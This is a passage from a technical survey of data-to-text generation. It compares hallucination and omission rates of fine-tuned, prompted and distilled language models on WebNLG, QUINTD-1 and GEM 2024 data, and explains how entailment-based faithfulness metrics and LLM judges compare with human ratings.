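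A judge can also report a plausible error rate while flagging the wrong texts. DeepSeek considered six of Nemotron's texts unfaithful and the human annotators nine, but only one text was flagged by both. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.07 for DeepSeek and slightly negative for GLM on Nemotron's texts. On T5's texts, it was 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.75 for GLM.

Priyanka and colleagues suggest that the judges agree where there are real errors, and that each raises false alarms where there are none. This fits T5, but Nemotron's nine elaborations were also real errors, and both judges missed nearly all of them. The researchers' recommendation to read the faithfulness scores as rates of corrupted names and contradictions is sounder. Read that way, the scores on the full test set are better for the prompted models under both the stricter and the more lenient judge. GLM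 found errors in 12.1% of T5-large's texts and 3.5% of Nemotron's.

The table may somewhat overstate the judges' performance. The second researcher saw the judges' explanations before making the final decision and may have been influenced by them, and errors that both the annotator and the judges missed are not counted. People can overlook plausible additions too, so there may also be more than twelve elaborations.

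### Which error to expect from which system

*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) also reports fewer errors from a prompted model than from a fine-tuned one. Six experts found major hallucinations in 40 of 100 WebNLG texts by fine-tuned BART and 5 of 100 by prompted Llama 3.3. Llama left facts out in 6 texts, about as often as it invented them, so additions don't dominate in every prompted model. Fine-tuned encoder-decoders are prone to every kind of error. On familiar graphs, they mainly risk dropping facts as the graph grows. On new schemas, they also corrupt names and choose wordings that don't fit the subject. In the 2020 WebNLG competition, raters scored how correctly each text described the facts it mentioned. The two BART systems whose scores collapsed on unseen categories lost 25 to 27 points for correctness, more than they lost for coverage or relevance.

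Training data can also affect which errors dominate. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on different datasets and tested it on new domains. They suspected that E2E's short texts had made the model too cautious for records with a lot of information. A model that is too cautious may hallucinate less but omit more.

Systems built on larger language models seem to handle a change of knowledge base better. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which crowdworkers rated the same English systems on graphs from DBpedia, the source of WebNLG, and from Wikidata. They gave each text two scores from 1 to 7, one for containing all the information in its data and one for containing only that information. Each cell gives the DBpedia score, then the Wikidata score.

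| System | Built on | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | rules and Mixtral-8x7B with retrieval | 5.75 → 6.03 | 5.50 → 5.81 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | rules and fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.48 → 5.69 | 5.48 → 5.72 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.44 → 5.42 | 5.38 → 5.24 |
| OSU CompLing | fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 4.77 → 4.69 | 4.64 → 4.49 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | rules and fine-tuned T5 | 4.59 → 4.34 | 4.50 → 4.12 |
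| RDFpyrealb | rules only | 5.72 → 5.42 | 5.47 → 5.00 |

All four systems that scored lower on Wikidata lost more on additions than on omissions, but they didn't necessarily invent more facts. RDFpyrealb lost the most on additions, although it uses only hand-written rules and so has little scope to make things up. Sedoc and colleagues think raters may mark down accuracy when a text reads unnaturally. The rating form also had no category for drift, so a rater who noticed a misworded relation had to treat it as an omission, an addition or both. Even the human-written WebNLG texts scored only 5.14 for omissions and 5.05 for additions, below most of the systems.

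The competition gives clearer evidence about records that contradict common knowledge. The organisers made some inputs false by swapping entities, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961, for example. The five systems that include a neural model scored 0.28 to 0.57 points lower on additions for these records than for true ones, and 0.05 to 0.30 lower on omissions. RDFpyrealb, which has no neural model, scored only 0.08 and 0.03 lower, so the raters were probably not just penalising false statements. When a record conflicts with what a model has learned, the model seems mainly to add or alter content rather than omit facts.

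Few studies annotate one system's errors on both seen and unseen data. Faille and colleagues annotated only errors in names and values, and did not count them separately for the seen and unseen parts of the WebNLG test set. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent labelled only the worst texts, probably all from new benchmarks, and Priyanka and colleagues pooled seen and unseen categories. The competitions compared the same systems on both kinds of data but collected ratings, which don't show whether a system changed the meaning of a relation or invented a fact. It is therefore unknown whether prompted models elaborate more on a new schema than on a familiar one.

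## Do large language models cope better with new domains and formats?

Larger models cope better, and for some of them, human ratings don't drop on small graphs from an unfamiliar knowledge base. Long records from web services are harder, and a strong commercial model from 2025 still made wrong or unsupported claims in more than a third of its texts about them.

### Records straight from the web

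Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, built QUINTD-1 by downloading records from public web services. The records came without human-written texts, so there were no reference answers for a model to memorise, as there are for WebNLG. Each of the five domains has 100 records for development and 100 for testing:

- *Wikidata*: a short list of facts in Markdown, to turn into a description
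- *Ice hockey*: a match record in JSON, to summarise
- *Phones*: a specification sheet in JSON from the website GSM Arena, to turn into a product description
- *Charts*: a time series in CSV from Our World in Data, such as vaccination rates in Thailand, to turn into a caption
- *Weather*: a five-day forecast in JSON, with several readings a day, to summarise

Only the Wikidata task closely resembles WebNLG. In the other four, the system also has to decide what to leave out. A Wikidata entry averages 122 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a chart averages more than 3,700.

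Since there are no references, evaluators compare each text with its record and give every error one of four labels. Song and colleagues explain the labels to their LLM judges with a record about Aditi Bhagwat, a television actor born on 18 January 1981:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The record contradicts it | She was born in 1991 |
| Not checkable | The record neither supports nor contradicts it | She is "popular" and "Indian" |
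| Misleading | It suggests something false | She "used to be" an actor, as if she had died |
| Other | Bad grammar, repetition or irrelevance | A remark about where the data comes from |

"Not checkable" covers most of what this report calls unsupported elaboration. Semantic drift has no label of its own, so a reversed relation would usually count as incorrect and a slightly broadened one as misleading or not checkable. Omissions don't count as errors.

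In 2024, between 76% and 86% of the texts generated by open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) contained at least one error.

### The same test with newer models

Song and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025. They prompted each model without worked examples, because the long records leave little room for them. They also fine-tuned each Qwen3 model on WebNLG, after converting its graphs into the three QUINTD-1 formats. GPT-5.1 marked the errors. Each cell gives the average number of errors per text and, in brackets, the share of texts with at least one.

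| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Phones | Charts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 (11%) | 0.37 (26%) | 1.05 (57%) | 0.53 (38%) | 0.76 (49%) |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 (33%) | 0.63 (47%) | 0.49 (34%) | 0.99 (61%) | 2.53 (92%) |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.09 (8%) | 0.02 (2%) | 0.65 (36%) | 0.43 (22%) | 1.86 (69%) |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.27 (22%) | 0.59 (40%) | 1.17 (69%) | 1.20 (73%) | 3.37 (98%) |
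| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.17 (15%) | 0.16 (14%) | 1.36 (76%) | 0.73 (27%) | 5.21 (72%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 (46%) | 1.38 (73%) | 1.22 (71%) | 2.11 (87%) | 6.10 (99%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.37 (26%) | 1.49 (75%) | 2.16 (80%) | 2.61 (77%) | 16.66 (96%) |

Averaged over the five domains, 60% of the texts by the prompted Qwen3-8B contained an error, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1. Models about the size of Qwen3-8B had errors in 76% to 86% of their texts in the 2024 study, so there has been some progress, although the two studies used different judges.

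GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted a record. It made 0.11 incorrect statements per text and 0.40 that the judge could not check. The prompted Nemotron model showed the same pattern in the 110-graph comparison, making no serious errors but adding plausible details. GPT-4.1's uncheckable statements were most common in texts about phones, where they made up 1.04 of its 1.05 errors per text. Song and colleagues think that large models learned a lot about consumer devices in pretraining. If so, models may add more details when they know a subject well.

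The format seems to matter less than the length of the record and the kind of writing required. Ice hockey and weather records both come as JSON, but ice hockey was the easiest domain for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and weather was the hardest. A hockey record has one final score to report, while a weather record has hundreds of numbers that the text has to condense without mixing up days.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors, but the study doesn't show how many fewer. The records are also old enough that a model trained in 2025 may have read about some of the same events. The hockey match printed as an example took place in November 2023, and the forecast is for January 2024.

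### Why fine-tuning helped the large model and not the small one

Fine-tuning on WebNLG reduced Qwen3-32B's errors in every domain except phones, four of the five. Most of the gain came from fewer additions. Uncheckable statements fell from 0.54 to 0.01 per text on ice hockey and from 0.39 to 0.03 on Wikidata. WebNLG's human-written texts stick closely to their graphs, and the model seems to have learned to do the same, even on records that look nothing like DBpedia triples. It also made fewer additions about phones, but it wrote more incorrect statements and more clumsy or repetitive passages.

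The smallest model improved only on Wikidata. On weather, the main change was that its forecasts grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767. Errors per forecast rose from 6.10 to 16.66, but errors per 100 tokens fell from about 4.8 to 2.2, partly because the judge counted a repeated passage as a single error. The share of forecasts with an error barely changed.

The longer forecasts were still worse, covering 29% of the important content by GPT-5.1's estimate, compared with 46% for the short ones. A plausible explanation is that WebNLG trains a model to state every fact it receives, so a small model given hundreds of values starts listing them and does not stop in time. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were mixed, with longer forecasts and more errors per text but fewer forecasts containing any error.

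Gemma 3, Google's open model family, behaved much the same way. The 27-billion version improved in all five domains after fine-tuning, and the 1-billion version got worse in four. (The small version's printed results for Wikidata and weather are almost identical, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

The choice of training data also mattered. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on E2E and on a filtered part of KELM, the collection of Wikidata graphs with machine-written texts. The E2E version made fewer errors than the WebNLG version on phones, 0.39 against 0.65, and none on ice hockey. But it left out far more, and its hockey reports scored 2.56 on a five-point scale for coverage, compared with 3.99 for the WebNLG version. The KELM version did worse on nearly everything. Its chart captions had 2.39 errors each, more than twice as many as the same model made without fine-tuning.

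### Teaching a small model with a large one

A developer may want a small model because it is cheaper to run, and there may be no human-written texts for the new domain. Distillation is one answer. A large model, the teacher, writes texts for records from the new domain, and a small model, the student, trains on the resulting pairs. For a record x and the teacher's text ỹ, training minimises

−log p(ỹ | x)

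which means that it raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's text.

Song and colleagues had only 100 development records per domain, so they made more in two ways:

1. *Subsampling* removes parts of a record. A hockey record has eight blocks, such as the home team and the score, and any non-empty selection of them makes a new record. This gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 versions per match and 25,500 in all. Weather records are too large for this, so the researchers kept only the core fields and a few fixed times of day.
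2. *Perturbation* changes values in a fifth of the selected records. The program swaps readings between two forecasts for the same time slot, for example, or alters numbers in a chart.

As a control, they downloaded 400 more real records per domain. The table gives errors per text for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, with the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

| Student's training records | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Phones | Charts | Weather |
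|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.38 | 3.94 | 6.78 |
| 500 real | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Subsampled | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Perturbed | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 4.88 |
| Subsampled and perturbed | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 4.47 |

When the student was trained on both kinds of altered record, 32% of its texts contained an error, compared with 75% for the same model when prompted. The altered records worked better than the extra real ones in four domains. Song and colleagues suspect the shortened records help most, because the teacher describes a simple record more reliably than a long one. On weather, where the teacher performs poorly, shortened records alone worked best, and adding perturbed ones more than doubled the errors.

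The student also picks up the teacher's strengths and weaknesses. The prompted Qwen3-32B wrote 0.54 uncheckable statements per hockey report, and a student trained on its texts wrote exactly as many. Students of the fine-tuned teacher wrote almost none. On phones, the prompted teacher did better than the fine-tuned one, and its students did better too.

In the researchers' summary, the student made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 and the prompted Qwen3-32B in four domains. This comparison uses the best version of the student for each domain, chosen by its scores on the test records, which biases the result in the student's favour. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 0.47 errors against 0.49 on phones. The student has also trained on up to tens of thousands of records in the schema, so only the teacher has to generalise to a new one.

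The student still got a date wrong in one printed forecast. It wrote that Goulding, in the United States, would have 7.46°C and overcast clouds on 4 January, but the record gives those values for 6 p.m. on 3 January. The forecast also gives a single temperature for each day, although the record has several.

### Did the student just say less?

A model can avoid errors by writing very little. To rule this out, Song and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to estimate how much of the important content each text covered. For Wikidata, every fact in the record counted as important. The table shows GPT-5.1's estimates for the best student and the best teacher in each domain.

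| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Phones | Charts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 91% | 74% | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 90% | 63% | 55% | 39% | 29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 93% | 77% | 75% | 49% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, best version | 92% | 78% | 76% | 61% | 46% |

The distilled student covered more than the prompted small model on phones and slightly more on Wikidata and ice hockey. It matched the prompted model on charts and covered less on weather, so some of its improvement on weather may come from saying less. Even the large model reported under half of what the judge considered important in a weather record. Song and colleagues conclude that the student consistently covers more than models of its own size, but this is true on average, not in every domain.

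### How far the judges agree with people

Nearly all of these figures depend on LLM judges. Song and colleagues checked them by having three of their team mark the errors in 240 texts. They took 12 records from each domain, picked so that every kind of error would occur, and used the texts that four systems wrote for each record.

Their counts mostly confirm the ranking. The student made fewer errors than the large teacher on phones (0.69 against 1.06), ice hockey (0.22 against 0.42) and charts (0.72 against 1.25). It made more on Wikidata (0.56 against 0.44) and about twice as many on weather (1.67 against 0.78).

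The researchers then compared the average number of errors that people and GPT-5.1 found in each system's output. The correlation was 0.94 on phones and weather, 0.90 on charts, 0.83 on Wikidata and 0.73 on ice hockey. They describe the agreement as above 0.90, which holds in three of the five domains. Each correlation is also based on only four systems, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does.

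The researchers measured agreement among the three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.90 for the average number of errors per system and 0.58 for the number of errors in a single text. For misleading statements it was about zero, even for the averages, so the figures for that category mean very little.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked the systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. On single texts the correlation was 0.67, and only 0.26 for uncheckable statements. In the 48 annotated weather texts, GPT-5.1 labelled 7 passages as misleading and Gemini labelled 57. GPT-5.1 found an error in 34% of the prompted Qwen3-32B's texts about phones and Gemini in 10%, and additions made up nearly all of the difference. The judges can therefore distinguish good systems from bad ones, but the share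 of texts with an error depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1's figures come only from GPT-5.1, a model from the same company.

### True, false and invented facts

QUINTD-1 changes the schema, the format, the length and the task all at once, so it cannot show whether a model succeeds by reading the record or by remembering the facts. The 2024 GEM shared task, the competition that compared systems on DBpedia and Wikidata graphs, included a test of this. The organisers took the design from Axelsson and Skantze, who had used it on ChatGPT in 2023. Each graph of two to seven triples comes in three versions:

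- *factual*: (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961)
- *counterfactual*, with the swapped entities: (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961)
- *fictional*, with names and values made up by a language model: (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397)

A system that relies on memory should struggle with both altered versions, because what it has learned conflicts with the data in a counterfactual graph and doesn't cover the data in a fictional one.

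Sedoc and colleagues published human ratings in 2025 for 180 graphs of each version from each source. The table gives the scores out of 7 for avoiding additions. DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the only entry that used GPT-4, was not entered in the Wikidata half.

| System | DBpedia: factual | Fictional | Counterfactual | Wikidata: factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.82 | 5.73 | 5.29 | – | – | – |
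| SaarLST | 5.61 | 5.76 | 5.14 | 6.15 | 5.76 | 5.53 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.59 | 5.47 | 5.38 | 6.05 | 5.39 | 5.71 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.56 | 5.48 | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.16 | 5.08 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.85 | 4.44 | 4.62 | 4.97 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.85 | 4.37 | 4.27 | 4.42 | 4.09 | 3.85 |
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.41 | 5.60 | 5.41 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 4.96 |

On the DBpedia graphs, the first four systems lost 0.21 to 0.53 points when the facts were false. When the facts were invented, they lost at most 0.12, and SaarLST gained slightly. So these systems handled unknown names fairly well but had trouble when a well-known name came with a wrong fact. The two weaker neural systems scored lower on both altered versions. OSU CompLing lost more on the invented facts than on the false ones.

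The Spanish ratings, which cover three systems, are also lowest on counterfactual graphs. In Spanish, however, OSU CompLing did as well on fictional graphs (5.84) as on factual ones (5.78), so its weakness on invented facts in English may not be general.

Losses on omissions were smaller. The GPT-4 entry scored 5.42 on factual, 5.21 on counterfactual and 5.35 on fictional graphs, well behind SaarLST, although the GPT-4 entry had the best average for avoiding additions on the DBpedia graphs. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, found that some omissions came from an earlier step in their system. Flan-T5, a smaller model that orders the triples and groups them into sentences before GPT-4 writes the text, had sometimes dropped triples. They did not count how often this happened. They also write that the system covers less than humans do,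 but in the organisers' table the human-written WebNLG texts score lower than the system on omissions, 5.14 against 5.42.

### Does memory explain the good scores on Wikidata?

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the larger language models may have performed so well on the Wikidata graphs because they were trained on Wikipedia, which covers most of the same facts. If they are right, the advantage should disappear when the facts are invented.

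Moving from DBpedia to Wikidata seems to have helped two systems avoid additions, but only on factual graphs. SaarLST's score rose by 0.54 points on factual graphs and did not rise on fictional ones. DipInfo-UniTo's rose by 0.46 on factual graphs and fell by 0.08 on fictional ones.

But RDFpyrealb followed the same pattern, losing 0.27 on factual graphs and 0.70 on fictional ones, even though its hand-written rules don't depend on any memory of Wikipedia. That difference of 0.43 compares with 0.54 for each of the two neural systems. The fictional Wikidata graphs may be harder to put into words, or harder to rate, than the fictional DBpedia ones, so the ratings don't show how much the models rely on memory for the Wikidata graphs. There is stronger evidence that false facts disrupt the models, because false facts barely changed the scores of the rule-based system.

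Four LLM judges rated the same texts. Their average score for the GPT-4 entry's additions fell only from 6.95 on factual graphs to 6.84 on counterfactual ones, while the crowdworkers' score fell by half a point. The LLM judges gave most texts close to the full 7 points, which left little room for a difference. They ranked the six systems that completed both halves in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.94 for additions. On individual texts, the correlation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

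## How does an entailment model check a text against its data?

Xu and colleagues measured the shares of error-free texts they reported for unfamiliar combinations of properties with an automatic check that Dušek and Kasner published in 2020. The check needs no human-written reference and no training on the dataset being tested. A correct text and its data should each follow from the other. If a fact in the data does not follow from the text, the text has left it out, and if the text does not follow from the data, it contains something extra. A classifier trained on ordinary English sentences decides whether the text and data follow from each other.

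### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

The classifier's task is natural language inference (NLI), which means judging how the meaning of one text relates to that of another. It reads a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and it assigns a probability to each of three labels. Dušek (2022), in *Large Neural Language Models for Data-to-text Generation*, explains the labels with the premise "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area":

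| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | entailment | The premise contains this fact |
| You can bring your kids to Blue Spice. | neutral | The premise neither supports it nor rules it out |
| Blue Spice is a coffee shop. | contradiction | The premise rules it out |

Entailment can hold in only one direction. A premise that says Blue Spice is a pub and gives its location entails "Blue Spice is a pub", but that sentence doesn't entail the premise because it leaves out the location. Two texts have the same content only if each entails the other, so a full comparison requires checking both directions.

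What counts as entailment depends on the model's training examples. Dušek and Kasner used a version of the pretrained language model RoBERTa that was fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took MultiNLI's premises from ten kinds of American English, including phone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

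The MultiNLI instructions told crowdworkers to rely on the premise "and what you know about the world". This standard is looser than faithfulness to the data, so a model trained on MultiNLI may accept an addition that common knowledge makes likely, such as calling John Blaha an astronaut.

People also disagree about what counts as entailment. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets. All five labels agreed for only 58% of the pairs, although an individual label matched the majority label 89% of the time. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", most workers labelled "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" as neutral, but one chose entailment.

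None of the ten genres contains database facts or encyclopaedia entries, so every data-to-text dataset is new to the model in style. Williams and colleagues kept five genres out of the training data, and the best of their three networks scored 72.1% on them, compared with 72.3% on the five it had trained on. These networks are older and much less accurate than RoBERTa, but the result suggests that networks can apply what they learn about entailment to unfamiliar kinds of writing.

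### The check, step by step

An NLI model takes sentences as input, so Dušek and Kasner first had to turn the data into sentences. The check then works as follows for a text t and the facts in its data.

1. A template turns each triple into a short sentence. For the property "area", the template is "[subject] is located in the [object]". The resulting sentences are the facts f₁ to fₙ.
2. To look for omissions, the model takes the whole text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable label for a fact, the metric counts that fact as omitted.
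3. To look for hallucinations, the model takes all the facts, joined into one passage, as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable label, the metric counts the text as containing a hallucination.
4. The results combine into one of four verdicts: OK, omission, hallucination, or omission and hallucination. For some purposes, a simpler verdict of OK or not OK is enough, for example when a program discards faulty outputs.
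5. The lowest entailment probability from all the checks becomes the confidence that the text is correct.

If e(p, h) is the probability that premise p entails hypothesis h, the last step is

confidence = min { e(t, f₁), …, e(t, fₙ), e(f₁…fₙ, t) }

A text has to pass every check to be correct, so its overall score is its lowest score on any check. The model tests the facts against the text one at a time, rather than all at once, to identify which ones are missing. Data with n facts therefore takes n + 1 checks, with one for each fact and one for whether the data supports the whole text.

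Dušek and Kasner wrote the eight E2E templates by hand. For WebNLG, a program made the templates by taking human-written training sentences that describe a single triple and replacing the names with slots. If a property had several templates, the program picked one at random. If it had none, the program used the backoff template "The [property] of [subject] is [object]."

In one worked example, the data has two triples, (Blue Spice, eat_type, pub) and (Blue Spice, area, riverside), and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

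| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | pass |
| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | hallucination |

The verdict is omission and hallucination, with a confidence of 0.04, and the omitted fact is that Blue Spice is a pub. This is correct, since the text leaves out the pub and the data contains nothing about children.

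The labels behind the verdict are less convincing. Children can visit some pubs, so the first and third rows should be neutral, but the model gave most of the probability to contradiction. In his 2022 slides, Dušek shows the same example with 97% and 99% on neutral, and he doesn't explain the difference. The difference doesn't affect the verdict, because the metric only checks whether entailment is the most probable label. But it is a reason not to use the other two labels to separate false statements from merely unsupported ones.

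The pass rule is also lenient, because with three labels a check can pass with an entailment probability just above one third. Users who want a stricter standard can set a minimum confidence score instead.

### How a changed meaning shows up

None of the four verdicts is specific to semantic drift. If the model judged every pair perfectly, its verdict on a text with semantic drift would depend on how the meaning had shifted.

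| Text | Text entails the fact | Fact entails the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaha has ties to San Antonio. | no | yes | omission |
| Blaha was born and raised in San Antonio. | yes | no | hallucination |
| Blaha lived in San Antonio. | no | no | both |
| Blaha was born in San Diego. | no | no | both |

A relation in the text that is vaguer than the one in the data counts as an omission, a more specific one as a hallucination, and a different one as both. A wrong value also counts as both, so adding up a system's omissions and hallucinations counts that error twice, whereas the slot error rate counts it once.

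The second check is needed when a text combines facts wrongly. One of Dušek's examples has three facts: the Alfa Romeo 164 is related to the Fiat Croma, it was assembled in Italy, and Italy's capital is Rome. In the generated text, the car "was assembled in Italy's capital, Rome". Each of the three facts follows from the text, so all the omission checks should pass, and only the check on the whole text can catch the error.

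### From verdicts to error rates

Researchers usually want a rate for a whole system. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, used the metric to evaluate a system that never trains on data-to-text pairs. It starts from templated facts, and models trained on Wikipedia text put these in order, group them and rewrite them as fluent prose. They calculated two rates:

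omission rate = facts that fail their check ÷ all facts

hallucination rate = texts that fail the second check ÷ all texts

The omission rate is per fact and the hallucination rate is per text, so they are not directly comparable. On WebNLG, the rule-based system UPF-FORGe had an omission rate of 0.075 and a hallucination rate of 0.101. WebNLG's test graphs have about 2.9 facts on average, so 0.075 per fact is roughly 22 omitted facts per 100 texts, compared with 10 texts flagged for hallucination.

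The second rate is per text because the text, unlike the data, isn't already divided into facts. Dušek and Kasner write that the hallucination check can't be split into simpler ones. A program could test one sentence at a time, but a sentence may begin with "he" or "it", which refers to something outside the sentence, and it may take several facts to support it. As a result, the metric gives the same verdict to a text with one unsupported adjective and a text with three invented sentences, and it doesn't locate the problem in either.

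Kasner and Dušek also read 100 WebNLG outputs from each version of their system and counted the errors, so their results show errors that the rates miss. The table compares two versions of the full system, one trained on all their Wikipedia examples and the other only on examples that had passed the same entailment check.

| | All examples | Filtered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate, per fact | 0.051 | 0.152 |
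| Hallucination rate, per text | 0.148 | 0.073 |
| Omissions found by hand, per 100 texts | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucinations found by hand, per 100 texts | 3 | 2 |
| Wrongly merged facts found by hand, per 100 texts | 39 | 37 |

The metric showed half as many hallucinations and three times as many omissions after filtering, but hand checks found almost no change. The metric flagged about 15 texts in 100 from the first version for hallucination, while the researchers found only three hallucinations, so it was probably detecting some of the wrongly merged facts. But it probably didn't detect most of them, since 39 such errors are unlikely to fit into 15 texts.

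The omission rates are harder to explain. At 2.9 facts per text, a rate of 0.152 would mean about 44 omitted facts in 100 texts, but the researchers found two. A wrong merge can make the metric report a false omission. If a text turns "X was born in Y" and "X worked as Z" into "X worked as Z in Y", the birthplace fails its check, while a human reader would see a merging error. But both versions merged facts wrongly about equally often, so this doesn't explain why the rate tripled. The manual counts cover only 100 texts per version and the rates cover the whole test set, but sampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

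A baseline that copied out the templated facts had error rates of zero. This is reasonable if the templates are correct, but a text that copied a misleading template would also pass, because the metric compares the text with the templates, not with the triples.

### Probabilities as precision and recall

Later researchers have also used the probabilities directly, without turning them into verdicts. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, which introduces a model trained to label individual errors, use the entailment metric as a baseline. Precision is the probability that the joined facts entail the text, and recall is the average probability that the text entails each fact. For Blue Spice, that gives:

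precision = 0.11

recall = (0.04 + 0.97) ÷ 2 = 0.505

Here recall is close to coverage, since the text expresses one fact out of two. Precision is a different kind of number. In the usual sense, it would be the share of the text's statements that the data supports. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues define it for their own metric as

precision = correct ÷ (correct + extra + incorrect)

The Blue Spice text makes one supported statement (the riverside) and one unsupported statement (the children), so its precision by this definition is 0.5. The entailment model's 0.11 is the probability that the text is supported as a whole. A text with one invented statement out of ten should have a precision of 0.9, but a good entailment model would give it a probability near zero. So when precision is computed by averaging entailment probabilities, the result is closer to the share of fully faithful texts than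 to the share of supported statements.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also compare which errors different metrics can locate. The entailment metric locates omitted and incorrect facts only indirectly, through the failed fact checks, and does not locate extra content.

### How often it agreed with raters and with a script

Dušek and Kasner tested the metric on outputs from two competitions. For WebNLG, they used 2,230 texts, from ten systems for each of 223 inputs. Crowdworkers had rated how correctly each text expressed the data on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 3 (correct), and the researchers counted a text as correct if its average rating was at least 2.5. For E2E, they used 13,230 texts, from 21 systems for each of 630 inputs. The crowd ratings from that competition were unreliable and overestimated the number of errors, so they compared the metric with the organisers' handcrafted pattern-matching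 script instead.

| | WebNLG, against ratings | E2E, against the script |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, OK or not OK | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy, four verdicts | – | 91.1% |
| Share of faulty texts that the metric flagged | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Share of flagged texts that were faulty | 79.6% | 91.0% |

The researchers compare these accuracies with random guessing, which would score 50%, or 25% with four verdicts. A fairer baseline is a checker that always gives the more common answer. Based on the table, about 53% of the WebNLG texts and 35% of the E2E texts counted as faulty, so this checker would score about 53% on WebNLG by rejecting every text and about 65% on E2E by accepting every text. The metric scores well above both.

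The confidence score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the WebNLG ratings, slightly higher than BLEU's. METEOR, a similar score that also matches related words, reached 0.73, but it needs human-written references. The metric worked about as well on large inputs as on small ones. The correlation between its errors and the number of input facts was −0.05 on WebNLG and −0.08 on E2E.

E2E's single domain and small set of attributes probably explain part of the difference between the datasets. The WebNLG ratings were also a rougher standard, partly because raters disliked bad grammar and partly because of the threshold, under which a text rated 3, 2 and 2 (an average of 2.33) counted as faulty.

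In a smaller E2E test, experts found 38 faulty texts among 400 outputs from the TGen system. The metric flagged 36 of them and gave seven false alarms, while the script flagged all 38 and gave two false alarms. The metric did much worse on 200 texts written by people, which are more varied. It found 50 of the 80 faulty ones and gave 30 false alarms. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 88.5% for the script and 60% for accepting every text.

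Most of the missed errors in the human texts involved one value, "restaurant". When the researchers ignored it, the share of faulty texts that the metric found rose from 62.5% to 97.6%. The model probably misses these errors because it treats a place that serves French food as a restaurant even if the record doesn't call it one. MultiNLI would allow this kind of everyday inference, though it fails a strict standard of faithfulness.

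### Who was right when they disagreed?

If the ratings or the script is wrong, a correct verdict from the metric is counted as an error. Dušek and Kasner therefore reread 100 disagreements from each dataset. They judged the metric correct in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases, and concluded that its true accuracy was probably higher than reported.

Some of the mistakes were clearly in the reference labels. In an example from the paper's *Supplementary Material*, a text says a restaurant offers food "for all the family", but the script marked the family-friendly attribute as omitted. The metric also caught additions unrelated to E2E's attributes that the script missed, such as calling a restaurant "beautiful".

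The metric sometimes reported errors that were not there. One WebNLG template described the language of the novel *Aenir* as "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", so the model marked the correct sentence "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination. It also reported an omission when a text used the name Asterix for a comic-book hero listed in the data as "Asterix (comicsCharacter)".

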